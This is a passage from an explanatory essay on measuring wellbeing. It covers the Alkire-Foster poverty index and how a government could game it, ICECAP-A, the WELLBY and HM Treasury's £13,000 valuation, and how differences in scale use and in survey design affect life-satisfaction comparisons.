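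Part of this gap is reasonable, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person, so it takes fewer dollars to match a year of life. But the year is also worth a smaller share of income in the poor country, about 6% compared with 11% in the rich one. If life expectancy in the poor country fell by a year while income grew by 7%, its HDI would rise. Defenders can fairly say that UNDP uses the index to compare countries and doesn't tell governments to maximise it, but that doesn't help a government that does try to.

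### The Alkire-Foster poverty measure

The HDI is built from national averages, so it can't show whether the people who lack schooling are also ill and poor. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) proposes a method that starts with individuals. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index applies this method to more than 100 developing countries (Alkire et al., 2022).

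Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the steps. Researchers choose a set of indicators and a cutoff for each, such as five years of schooling. A person below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator. Each deprivation has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the sum of a person's weighted deprivations is their deprivation score. People count as poor if their score reaches a second cutoff, which is one third in the global index. The formula is then

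*M*₀ = *H* × *A*

where *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is the average deprivation score among the poor, called the intensity of poverty.

The second cutoff is a compromise. Counting everyone with a single deprivation as poor would include a comfortable shopkeeper who left school early, while requiring every deprivation would exclude a person who lacked everything except good health. The choice of cutoff between these extremes is a matter of judgement. *The 1/3 problem in India's poverty estimation*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, criticises the cutoff of one third in India's national index as arbitrary.

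Alkire and Foster recommend trying other cutoffs to see whether the conclusions change. They did this with 2004 survey data on almost 46,000 American adults, using four indicators: income, health, health insurance and schooling. Hispanic adults had the highest poverty, followed by African American and then white adults, whether the cutoff was one deprivation or all four. Hispanic adults made up 37.5% of people below the income line but 46.6% of those with at least two deprivations, largely because many had no health insurance or high school diploma.

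The method works with ordinal data because it uses only whether a person is above or below each cutoff. But this also means it counts an adult with four years of schooling the same as one with none.

A more serious problem appears when someone tries to lower the index as cheaply as possible. Imagine ten people. Seven have no deprivations, and three have deprivation scores of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, so all three are poor under a cutoff of one third. A charity can afford to take 0.05 off one person's score, roughly the weight of electricity in the global index.

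| | Scores of the three people | Share who are poor (*H*) | Average intensity (*A*) | Index (*M*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 30% | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| Help the first person | 0.30, 0.50, 0.65 | 20% | 0.575 | 0.115 |
| Help the worst-off person | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 | 30% | 0.483 | 0.145 |

Helping the first person lowers the index by 0.035, while giving the same help to the worst-off person lowers it by only 0.005. The first person's score drops below the cutoff, so the index no longer counts any of her deprivations, even though she still has most of them. A government could even let the worst-off person's score rise from 0.65 to 0.95 and still lower the index from 0.150 to 0.145 by moving the first person below the cutoff.

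Alkire and colleagues recommend publishing *H* and *A* alongside the index, which would help an auditor notice this. In the second row of the table, fewer people are poor but the average intensity has gone up. That pattern doesn't prove that anyone neglected the poorest, since it can also appear when people near the cutoff are the easiest to reach. Counting everyone's deprivations, with no second cutoff, would remove the jump, and helping either person would then lower the index by 0.005. But the index would again include the shopkeeper who left school early. Alkire and Foster also offer a version that gives more weight to deeper shortfalls, but it needs cardinal data and keeps the jump at the second cutoff.

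Alkire and Foster suggest reading *M*₀ as a measure of "unfreedom", reasoning that people who lack a basic functioning probably lack the capability too. This is convincing for clean water or the survival of one's children, which hardly anyone chooses to go without, but less so for schooling, which some people turn down. The index records achievements, so a person who is fasting could count as deprived in nutrition.

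### ICECAP-A

ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire for adults, comes closer to measuring freedom because its questions are about what people are able to do. Its designers intended it for judging the benefits of health and social care. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, they held 36 interviews to find out what mattered in people's lives and another 18 to settle the wording. They arrived at five attributes:

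- stability: feeling settled and secure
- attachment: having love, friendship and support
- autonomy: being independent
- achievement: achieving things and making progress
- enjoyment: having enjoyment and pleasure

People choose one of four levels for each attribute, from no capability to full capability, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. The weights come from a best-worst scaling survey, in which participants see a profile and pick the best and the worst thing about living that way. Researchers use these choices to estimate a weight for each level, on a scale from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). Unlike in a time trade-off, participants don't say what they would give up to improve their lives. The weights therefore reflect what people find most striking in a description of a life, which may differ from what they would make sacrifices for.

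It is also unclear how well people separate what they can do from what they do. When asked whether she can have friendship, a person may just think about whether she has friends. *Do capability and functioning differ?* addresses this with a redesigned version in which people in the UK gave two answers for each attribute, one for what they were able to do and one for what they did. A researcher can then at least see when someone reports a freedom she doesn't use.

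Because people describe their own freedom, adaptive preferences could affect this measure too. Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, looked for signs of this in answers from more than 6,800 people in five countries. They tested whether people with the same overall level of capability answered each question the same way, whatever their age, sex, education or health. The answers were similar enough to compare the groups' averages. An earlier study of skin patients did not find this similarity between groups that differed in age, marital status or how badly the disease affected their lives.

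The test also can't detect a distortion that affects all five questions equally. If illness lowered people's expectations in this way, their answers would still fit together, but they would appear to have more capability than they do. The result is therefore evidence against uneven distortion, but it can't show that sick or poor people judge their freedom by the same standard as everyone else.

### Using the measures in other cultures

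Some critics say that capability lists present Western values as universal. Nussbaum, an American philosopher, gives individual choice a large place in her list. The social scientist Charles Gore adds that some goods belong to groups. One person cannot have a shared language alone, for example, so a measure based only on individuals may miss its loss.

Nussbaum replies that her list is deliberately general so that each country can work out the details for itself. Germany and the United States, for instance, both protect free speech but limit it differently. Sen points out that support for freedom and tolerance is not only Western, and cites the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. He also thinks that traditions matter because people value them on reflection, so a community's leaders can't decide for its members whether a tradition is worth keeping. This argument is strong when men reject schooling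 for girls in the name of culture, but weaker against Gore, because a language can die out even if every speaker would have liked to keep it.

The charge of bias is weaker against the HDI and the poverty index, since people almost everywhere want to live long and see their children survive. The indices' weights and omissions are easier to dispute, as the discussions in Pakistan suggest. The charge is stronger against ICECAP-A, because its attributes come from interviews in one country.

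Researchers have translated the ICECAP-A questionnaire with mixed results. In a Dutch sample of 1,002 people, *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* found that it distinguished between groups as expected. The 252 people who answered again two weeks later gave fairly consistent answers, with a reliability of 0.79 out of 1. But Ubels and Schlander (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Validation Study Of The German And English Versions*, found that Germans answered differently from people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, even at the same overall level of capability. Results from the four English-speaking countries were comparable with each other. A gap between the German and British averages could therefore come from the questionnaire, and the researchers could not tell whether Germans answered differently because of the translation or because of a deeper difference in understanding.

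The Chinese version required changes to the concepts themselves. In *Adaptation and assessments of the Chinese version of the ICECAP-A measurement*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) replaced "being settled" with "stability", and "friendship" with "kindness" because people felt uncomfortable talking about love and friendship. A panel of four experts and eight members of the research team agreed that the five attributes were enough to assess wellbeing in China. This shows only that a small group of academics and students accepted the British list, and interviews with Chinese farmers or factory workers might have produced a different one. The online survey that followed doesn't rule this out, since 69% of its 975 respondents had at least a bachelor's degree.

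The Chinese researchers also had to use British weights. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a later study in China, used them too because there were still no Chinese weights. Its scores therefore combine Chinese parents' answers with the British public's view of how much independence matters compared with love or achievement.

### Options that exist only on paper

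Measuring freedom, unlike measuring achievements, creates a risk that officials will add options people can't use. Suppose a ministry earns credit for every girl who has a school place. It can create places by decree in schools that have no teacher or that girls can't safely walk to. This raises the official number of options without expanding the girls' capability sets.

Counting the girls who attend would expose the empty places. But if the ministry were scored on attendance, it could raise its score by forcing girls to attend, and it would gain nothing by respecting a family's decision to teach a daughter at home. Inspectors could instead visit girls who are not in school and ask them why. They would discover the missing teachers and the dangerous roads. If a girl said she never wanted to go, her answer would be harder to interpret, because she may have learned not to want it.

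## Life satisfaction: from a survey answer to a WELLBY

Someone has to decide which freedoms go on a list of capabilities and how much each one counts. In a life satisfaction survey, respondents make both decisions themselves when they give their lives a single score. Researchers then work out what raises or lowers that score.

### The questions

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". The Gallup World Poll, which surveys people in most countries, uses a question called the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder whose top step, 10, is "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst. They then say which step they are on now.

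Researchers often treat the two questions as interchangeable. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a workshop briefing written with AI assistance, warns that they may capture slightly different things. A contented farmer who can easily imagine a richer life might answer 8 to the first and 5 to the second. Across more than 90 countries, national averages on the two questions correlate at 0.75, which is high but still allows some countries to rank differently on each.

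Both questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole, whereas measures of momentary feeling record how people feel as they go about their lives. The Office for National Statistics also asks how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday. In experience sampling, which the Happier Lives Institute describes as the gold standard for measuring happiness, researchers prompt people during the day to record their feelings. These feelings vary over the week and tend to improve with age, while judgements about life as a whole stay the same from day to day and are often lowest in middle age.

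### From points to pounds

If Alice's life satisfaction rises from 3 to 4 out of 10 for a year, or from 3 to 5 for six months, she gains one WELLBY.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how British officials can put a money value on such a gain. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The guidance values one point for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The benefit to each participant is therefore 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year, with a range of £2,000 to £3,200. Officials use the same £13,000 for everyone, whatever their income.

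Analysts estimate how much a policy or a misfortune affects life satisfaction by comparing the scores of people in different circumstances, rather than by asking people about the effect. British data, for example, link unemployment to a loss of 0.46 points on top of the effect of losing a wage, and the guidance values those 0.46 points at £5,980 a year. The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that unemployment caused the drop, since unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments. It also warns that a question about life as a whole is unlikely to register small changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema.

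### Where the £13,000 comes from

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. One starts from the value HM Treasury places on a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices, which is about twice what NICE will normally pay for one. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the guidance assumes that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead. A year in full health is then worth seven points more than being dead, so one point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The evidence for choosing 1 is weak, and a small British study put the score equivalent to being dead at about 2, which would raise the value of a point to roughly £11,700.

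The other estimate comes from the effect of income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and the guidance converts his result to the 0 to 10 scale:

life satisfaction = constant + 1.96 × ln(income)

An extra pound therefore adds (1.96 ÷ income) points, so one point costs income ÷ 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673, that is £15,649.

The effect of income is hard to estimate, and HM Treasury acknowledges that this method is very sensitive to the estimate. For example, in a large set of American survey data discussed below, the figure corresponding to 1.96 is only 0.40, which would make a point worth about £76,000. The American figure can't directly replace 1.96, because it is a simple association between income and answers to the Cantril ladder.

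HM Treasury rounds the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and uses the midpoint, £13,000. Neither calculation produces that figure, so it is best read as a convention that keeps departments consistent.

### The guidance since February 2026

*The Green Book (2026)*, published in February, is the new edition of HM Treasury's main guide to judging spending proposals. It still accepts wellbeing valuation and defines the WELLBY, but refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for the WELLBY's value. The £13,000 figure from 2021 therefore still applies, and officials adjust it for inflation and economic growth.

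On 23 June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in Parliament whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). She replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, and she offered a meeting with a minister but didn't promise an update. HM Treasury revised the Green Book again on 28 October to change how officials discount future costs and benefits.

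The new edition also restricts the use of summary figures such as benefit-cost ratios to comparing different ways of meeting the same objective, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). An official can therefore use WELLBYs to help choose between two programmes for lonely pensioners, but shouldn't use a benefit-cost ratio to rank those programmes against a railway line. Supporters of the WELLBY want to use it for wider comparisons of that kind.

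### Whether one question can cover everything

The Happier Lives Institute argues that if health, income and freedom matter because they make people's lives go better, they should affect how people rate their lives. Nobody then has to decide how much freedom is worth in money. If doubling someone's income and giving them a certain amount of freedom each raise life satisfaction by 0.5 points, the two count equally. The scores also come from people rating their own lives, while the weights in a QALY come mostly from people imagining an illness.

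In *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2022) says that supporters see the measure as comprehensive, because it is supposed to cover everything that matters to a person, and democratic, because everyone's answer counts equally.

Alexandrova doubts that people balance all their values when they answer. They usually take about 30 seconds, which is little time to weigh a bad back against a good marriage and an insecure job. Some may instead report their mood or compare themselves with their neighbours. The scores respond to events such as unemployment and illness, but not necessarily in proportion to how much people care about each one.

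Large samples reduce the effect of passing moods but not of something most people overlook, so defenders are only partly right that such problems shrink as samples grow. If hardly anyone thinks about clean air when rating their life, the ratings will understate its importance, however many people take part. People also sometimes choose things they expect to leave them less satisfied, which suggests they care about more than the score measures.

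Alexandrova imagines a town deciding whether to fund a library that would make residents better informed but worsen their mental health. An expert could give the town a single figure in WELLBYs and say it reflects how residents weigh being informed against mental health. But residents only rated their own lives. They weren't asked about this trade-off or what they want for their town. Alexandrova would rather publish several indicators and let people argue openly about which matters most.

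That is a good way to decide about one library, but it is less practical for a charity choosing between hundreds of programmes, because its staff will trade benefits off against each other whether or not they write down the rate. Life satisfaction at least gives them a rate that others can check. They should still look separately at benefits that people are likely to overlook when they rate their life satisfaction.

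### Whether every step is the same size

Adding up WELLBYs also requires linearity, the assumption that a step from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as a step from 7 to 8. HM Treasury acknowledges that most studies of life satisfaction make this assumption. Whether a step means the same to different people is a separate problem.

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some monotonic rescaling could reverse virtually any finding based on such scales. A monotonic rescaling makes some steps longer and others shorter but keeps the scores in the same order.

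Two imaginary villages have two people each. In the first, both people answer 6. In the second, one answers 3 and the other 8. The first village has the higher average, at 6 compared with 5.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 is really three times as long as every other step, an answer of 8 should count as 10. The second village's average then rises to 6.5, above the first's, even though nobody has changed their answer.

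Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, use a formula that shows when this can happen. For two groups, it amounts to:

difference in averages = Σ Δₖ × sₖ

Here Δₖ is the length of the step from *k* to *k* + 1, and sₖ is the difference between the groups in the share of people who answer above *k*. The first village leads on the three steps between 3 and 6, where all its people answer above *k* but only half of the second village's do. It trails on the two steps between 6 and 8, so stretching either of those can reverse the result. If one group led on every step, no rescaling could put it behind.

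A possible rescaling may still be very unlike the way people use the scale. To find out how they use it, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the UK and the United States in April 2026. Participants first rated their life satisfaction, then saw a line with a slider for each score. The two end sliders were fixed, and the others started at random positions. Participants moved these to show how far apart the scores had seemed when they answered.

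The researchers scored how unevenly each person spaced the steps of the scale, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was about 0.17 among people who passed attention and comprehension checks. More than a third said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. The stretched scale in the village example also scores 0.17, so it is about as uneven as the average participant's.

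The slider task is demanding, and people may not know how they used the scale. But other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, so the researchers could calculate how much height each step covered. The average unevenness was 0.14. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

### What survives a change of scale

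Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, which contained 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven scale that would reverse its direction, for example from a benefit to a harm. They could reverse about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any monotonic rescaling, and about 25% if they allowed only rescalings in the plausible range.

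The 60% is lower than Bond and Lang's "virtually any" partly because Bond and Lang also considered that two people who both answer 7 may not be equally satisfied. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether such differences matter by also collecting answers on a continuous scale, and the results barely changed.

The 25% overstates the risk to published conclusions. About four fifths of the estimates are for background variables that the papers did not print. Among the estimates that papers drew conclusions from, almost none of those statistically significant at the 5% level changed direction within the plausible range. An estimate also counts as reversible if even one plausible scale reverses it, and that may not be the scale people use. Other survey measures have the same problem. In the top five economics journals, results based on survey scales for trust or attitudes to risk were reversible more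 often than results on wellbeing.

The sizes of effects are much less robust to rescaling than their direction. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's American data from more than 1.2 million people, no rescaling can make unemployment look good. If the steps between answers are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to offset the harm of unemployment. With plausible changes to the steps, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

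This matters most to an optimiser, which has to choose between things already known to help. A researcher who asks whether unemployment makes people less satisfied needs only the direction of the effect, but a government dividing a budget needs to know how much preventing unemployment is worth compared with raising incomes.

Suppose a fixed budget can either save ten people from a year of unemployment or multiply the incomes of 30 people by about 2.7 for a year, which raises the logarithm of each income by one. Across nine studies that measured both effects, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the average harm of unemployment could be two to five times the benefit of that rise in income, within the plausible range of scales. If the benefit counts as one point per person and the harm is twice as large, the jobs programme scores 20 and the income programme 30. If the harm is five times as large,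 the jobs programme scores 50 and the income programme still scores 30. Both programmes help people on either scale, but which one is the better use of the money depends on the scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers report how much such trade-offs could change if the steps on the survey scale were spaced differently. An official could then see whether the best option remains the best across the plausible range or depends on one particular spacing.

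### Comparing therapy, cash and malaria nets

Charities face a further difficulty, because many trials never ask about life satisfaction. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Uganda and Zambia, produced 71.3 WELLBYs per $1,000. Its figure for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, was 7.5. Researchers have also tried to compare both with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Each comparison needs a different chain of conversions:

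| Programme | What the trials mainly measure | What researchers must convert or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Symptoms of depression | Symptoms into life satisfaction, then how long the effect lasts |
| Cash | Life satisfaction, in at least one major trial | How long the effect lasts |
| Malaria nets | Child deaths and cases of malaria | Deaths and illness into DALYs, then DALYs into WELLBYs |

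For therapy, the Happier Lives Institute first expresses the effect in standard deviations, which measure a change relative to the usual spread of scores. Life satisfaction scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the institute counts an improvement of one standard deviation as 2 points. If therapy reduces depression by half a standard deviation, the institute credits participants with a 1-point gain in life satisfaction.

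This conversion assumes that life satisfaction improves as much as the symptoms do. A woman may sleep better and cry less after therapy but still be unable to pay her children's school fees, so her symptoms could improve more than her satisfaction with life. The conversion can also exaggerate the gain because of how trial participants are selected. People in a depression trial were all chosen because they were depressed, so their scores may be closer together than those of the general public. The same improvement then amounts to more standard deviations, each of which is converted into 2 points.

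The next step is to decide how long the gain lasts. A 1-point gain that fades steadily to nothing adds up to 1 WELLBY if it takes two years to fade, and 2 if it takes four. According to The Unjournal, studies of StrongMinds typically follow participants for only three to six months, so much of the total depends on what researchers assume happens afterwards.

In 2023, GiveWell questioned both the conversion from depression scores and the assumed duration. It also worried that participants might tell interviewers what they thought the charity wanted to hear, and that studies with disappointing results might have gone unpublished. By November 2024, the Happier Lives Institute's estimate for StrongMinds had fallen to about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. Therapy may still be an excellent use of money, but estimates that can change this much are a weak basis for choosing between charities with similar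 scores.

Malaria nets need a different conversion because their main benefit is keeping children alive. Researchers estimate how many years of life the nets save and how satisfied the children would be in those years. An extra year at 7 out of 10 is worth 7 WELLBYs if a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person, but only 5 if that neutral point is 2.

Nets also prevent illness. One way to count this in WELLBYs is to treat each DALY averted as seven WELLBYs, based on HM Treasury's assumption that a QALY is worth seven points. But a fixed rate keeps the judgements behind the DALY's disability weights, and the Happier Lives Institute prefers WELLBYs partly because it thinks such judgements are biased.

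Unequal steps can distort the comparison too. Suppose that, for the same cost, therapy moves depressed women from 3 to 4 and cash moves the same number of poor people from 5 to 6. The two programmes produce the same number of WELLBYs, but if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as long as the step from 5 to 6, therapy does 50% more good. David Reinstein of The Unjournal considers equal steps the least plausible and most important of the assumptions behind the WELLBY.

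Randomisation helps within a single trial, because people who receive the programme and people who don't should use the scale in similar ways on average. But it can't make a therapy trial in Uganda comparable with a cash trial in Kenya. Kaiser and Lepinteur's evidence on the size of the scale's steps doesn't establish that the two are comparable, since it comes from adults in Britain and America. Asking about life satisfaction in every therapy trial would remove the need to convert depression scores, but comparing therapy with malaria nets would still require a value for each year of a child's life.

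## Whether scores can be compared across people, countries and years

A funder who compares therapy in Uganda with cash in Kenya needs the steps on the scale to be equal and the answers to mean the same thing in both places. Kaiser and Lepinteur point out that a 6 out of 10 might mean different things to you and me, or something different to me than it did a year ago. Economists call the way a person turns a judgement into a number their scale use.

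### Shift and stretch

Some people give higher numbers than others whatever the question, which is a shift. Some spread their answers more widely, which is a stretch. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, combine the two in one formula. On a scale from 0 to 10, and leaving out random error, it amounts to:

answer = 6 + shift + stretch × (*w* − 6)

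Here *w* is the answer an average respondent, with a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, would give if they were living this person's life. The 6 is the point around which people's answers spread out. The researchers estimated it at about 60 on the 0 to 100 scale they used.

Suppose Nora has a shift of 1 and a stretch of 1, while Sam has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 0.5.

| Average respondent's answer (*w*) | Nora's answer | Sam's answer |
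|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 |

Suppose Nora and Sam both rate their satisfaction at 7, but an average respondent would rate Nora's life at 6 and Sam's at 8. Now suppose a programme improves both of their lives from 4 to 8 on the average respondent's scale. Nora's answer rises by four points and Sam's by two, so an official would conclude that Nora had gained twice as much. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer corrects for a tendency to answer consistently higher or lower than others, but not for differences in how much people's answers move when their lives improve by the same amount.

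### Vignettes and grey circles

People who rate their own lives highly may have good lives or may score generously, and their ratings alone can't distinguish the two. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed also asking everyone to rate the lives of the same imaginary people. A short description, called an anchoring vignette, might describe a man of 40 with a steady job, a happy marriage and a bad back. If Nora gives his life an 8 and Sam gives it a 7, the difference should come from how they use the scale.

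The correction works only if both people picture the same man. The economist Angus Deaton objected that people differ in how much they sympathise with a stranger and in how they fill in what the description leaves out. Someone who is lonely may imagine that the man has no friends and give him a low rating. That rating would partly reflect her own life, and a correction based on it would remove a real difference in wellbeing.

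Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid this with what they call calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes on fairly narrow topics, such as how well a person can remember things. In others, which had nothing to do with wellbeing, people rated how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. Everyone used the same 0 to 100 slider for these questions as for questions about their own lives.

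The respondents were Americans who do small paid tasks on Amazon's website Mechanical Turk. Of the 5,970 who finished the survey, 3,358 remained in the main sample after checks on answer quality. People who gave high ratings to the circles, lines and maps also tended to rate their own lives highly. The correlation was only 0.12, but a circle's darkness has nothing to do with how anyone's life is going, so some of the variation in wellbeing scores probably comes from differences in how people use the scale. The correlation between people's ratings of the vignettes and of their own lives was 0.39. That may be because people rate imaginary lives much as they rate their own, or because they project their own circumstances onto the vignettes, as Deaton feared.

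The researchers estimated that 95% of respondents have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so the same improvement in life would move the answer of someone at the top of that range four times as far as the answer of someone at the bottom. Age, income, education and other background characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in stretch and 7% of the variation in shift. Most of the differences are therefore between people with similar backgrounds, and they partly cancel out in group averages.

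In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the questions, and the rest was specific to particular topics. A correction based on questions about circles and maps can therefore remove only part of the variation in how people use the life satisfaction scale.

### What the correction changes

Researchers can check the method by comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in feet and inches. If scale use and random error were the only reasons for a mismatch, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1 after correction. The correction raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

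The correction also cut measured inequality in wellbeing by more than half. Differences in how people use the scale accounted for only about a fifth of that reduction. The rest came from removing response error, such as careless or inconsistent answers. The researchers had to assume that people make errors of the same size when rating circles as when rating their lives. They think people probably make larger errors about their lives, in which case true inequality is even lower than the corrected figure.

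Correcting for differences in how groups use the scale barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and circumstances such as income, unemployment and marriage, but it did change several results for anxiety. This is because groups' use of the scale differs more at some points than at others. The average life satisfaction answer was near 70 out of 100, where different groups gave similar ratings to the calibration questions, while the average answer about being free of anxiety was near 55, where many groups' ratings diverged.

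The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) contains two reviews of this work, one by Caspar Kaiser, who ran the slider experiment with Lepinteur. Kaiser considers the small change in the life satisfaction results the most important finding, and good news for measures such as the WELLBY. But he wants to see the finding repeated in other countries and in more traditional surveys, because the sample was mostly American online workers. This seriously limits its use for comparing charities in Uganda and Kenya. People who rate things online for a living may also have unusually fixed habits when using a slider.

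Kaiser also raises a problem with the questions themselves. Almost everyone sees the same grey circle, but how they rate its darkness may be a poor guide to how they rate their lives. A vignette about life satisfaction is closer to the subject, but people are less likely to picture the same thing. It isn't clear that any question can avoid both problems.

The other reviewer, Alberto Prati, worries about the number of extra questions. Large surveys have little room for them, and he suspects this is one reason nobody has used vignettes on a large scale in 20 years. Even with 18 calibration questions, Benjamin and colleagues' estimates for individuals were noisy, so they correct averages and relationships across a whole sample and advise against correcting one person's score. Prati doubts that two or three questions, the most that most surveys could add, would be enough.

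### Whether a questionnaire works the same way everywhere

Averaging reduces random differences in how individuals answer, but not habits of answering that a whole country shares. Psychologists look for such habits by testing for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying satisfaction answer the same way regardless of their group.

The test needs several questions about the same thing. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, such as one saying that life is close to one's ideal, and people rate how far they agree with each. For each statement, the model is:

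answer = starting point + slope × satisfaction + error

If the slopes are the same in two countries, a given rise in satisfaction moves the answers by the same amount in both, and researchers can compare how satisfaction relates to income or marriage. To compare the two countries' averages, they also need the starting points to match. The German version of the ICECAP-A did not meet this standard.

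Swami, Stieger and colleagues ran the test across 65 nations and 40 languages in *Life satisfaction around the world*. The slopes were similar enough everywhere. The starting points matched across age groups and gender identities, but only partly across nations. This is a fairly good result for a questionnaire in so many languages, and it suggests that people in most places take the five statements to be about the same thing.

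As with the ICECAP-A, the test can't detect a distortion that affects every answer equally. If people in one country thought it boastful to agree with any of the five statements, they would look less satisfied. The test also needs more than one question, and most governments and the best-known international rankings use only one.

### Different surveys, different rankings

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer to the Cantril ladder in the Gallup World Poll. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2025) checks whether a similar survey or a slightly different question would produce the same order. It compares Gallup's results with those of the World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey of 22 countries. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists put countries in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are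 unrelated.

| First ranking | Second ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, life satisfaction | Gallup, ladder | 0.92 |
| Global Flourishing Study, life satisfaction | Global Flourishing Study, ladder | 0.59 |
| Gallup, ladder | Global Flourishing Study, ladder | 0.80 |
| World Values Survey, life satisfaction | Gallup, life satisfaction | 0.69 |
| World Values Survey, life satisfaction | Global Flourishing Study, life satisfaction | 0.56 |
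| World Values Survey, life satisfaction | Global Flourishing Study, ladder | 0.75 |

These figures rule out the simplest explanations. The disagreement can't be explained by the two questions measuring different things, because the World Values Survey's life satisfaction ranking is closer to the Global Flourishing Study's ladder ranking than to that study's life satisfaction ranking. Differences in how each organisation runs its survey can't explain it either, because the two questions would then agree within each survey. They do in Gallup's but not in the Global Flourishing Study, even though its interviewers ask the questions close together and tell people to keep the ladder in mind for both.

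Rapid changes in people's lives don't explain the gaps either, because Gallup's national averages change little from year to year and differ from the Global Flourishing Study's in a consistent way. Gallup's ranking is therefore reliable, though not necessarily valid.

Egypt is the most striking case in the Global Flourishing Study. It comes near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, with averages 2.7 points apart, although the same people answered both questions. The most common life satisfaction answer was 10 among Egyptians on every step of the ladder, and the most common ladder answer was 5 at every level of life satisfaction except 0. Among Tanzanians who put themselves on the bottom step, the most common life satisfaction answer was 0, but nearly half as many answered 10.

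Such answers are hard to explain by any level of wellbeing. Barrington-Leigh suggests some people may be answering almost at random, and recommends interviewing respondents about what they had in mind. In Japan, Argentina and the English-speaking countries, people tended to give the same or similar answers to both questions. A ranking that includes Japan and Egypt therefore mixes answers of very different quality.

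### Why the causes of satisfaction look steadier

Barrington-Leigh also used the Global Flourishing Study to estimate how answers to each question relate to 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, in each of the 22 countries. This gave 330 pairs of estimates, each with one for life satisfaction and one for the ladder. Most pairs agreed closely, even in Egypt. A clear exception was the effect of gender in Tanzania.

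The rankings can be unstable even when these relationships hold, because a shift shared by everyone in a country cancels out in comparisons within that country. Suppose employed people in one country rate their lives at 7 on average and unemployed people at 6. If a different survey leads everyone to answer two points higher, the averages become 9 and 8. The country moves far up the ranking, but the gap between the two groups is still one point.

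The same reasoning reconciles Barrington-Leigh's results with the 65-nation test. Matching slopes are enough to compare relationships, but comparing national averages also requires matching starting points, and these matched only in part. The test also used one questionnaire under similar conditions, so it couldn't show what happens when the survey or the question changes.

Barrington-Leigh's estimates agree between the two questions within each country, which is reassuring for a government choosing between job creation and tax cuts at home. But many of the estimates differ widely from one country to another, which makes them less helpful to a charity choosing between countries. Those differences may be real, since losing a job is worse where there is no unemployment benefit, or people in some countries may use more of the scale. If Kenyans used twice as much of the scale as Ugandans, a programme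 that did the same good in both countries would appear to produce twice as many WELLBYs in Kenya.

Using national averages to decide where help is most needed is even riskier. A charity that relied on the Global Flourishing Study might ignore Egypt or put it near the top of its list, depending on which of the two questions it used.

### Habits of answering and ideals of happiness

People have general habits of answering survey questions, which psychologists call response styles. Some people agree with almost any statement or give high ratings to almost anything, which shifts their scores. Others favour the ends of the scale or its middle, which stretches or compresses the differences between their scores. Researchers have often found that East Asian respondents choose middle options more than North Americans do. This habit pulls a national average towards the midpoint, so a satisfied population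 looks less satisfied than it is and a dissatisfied one looks more satisfied.

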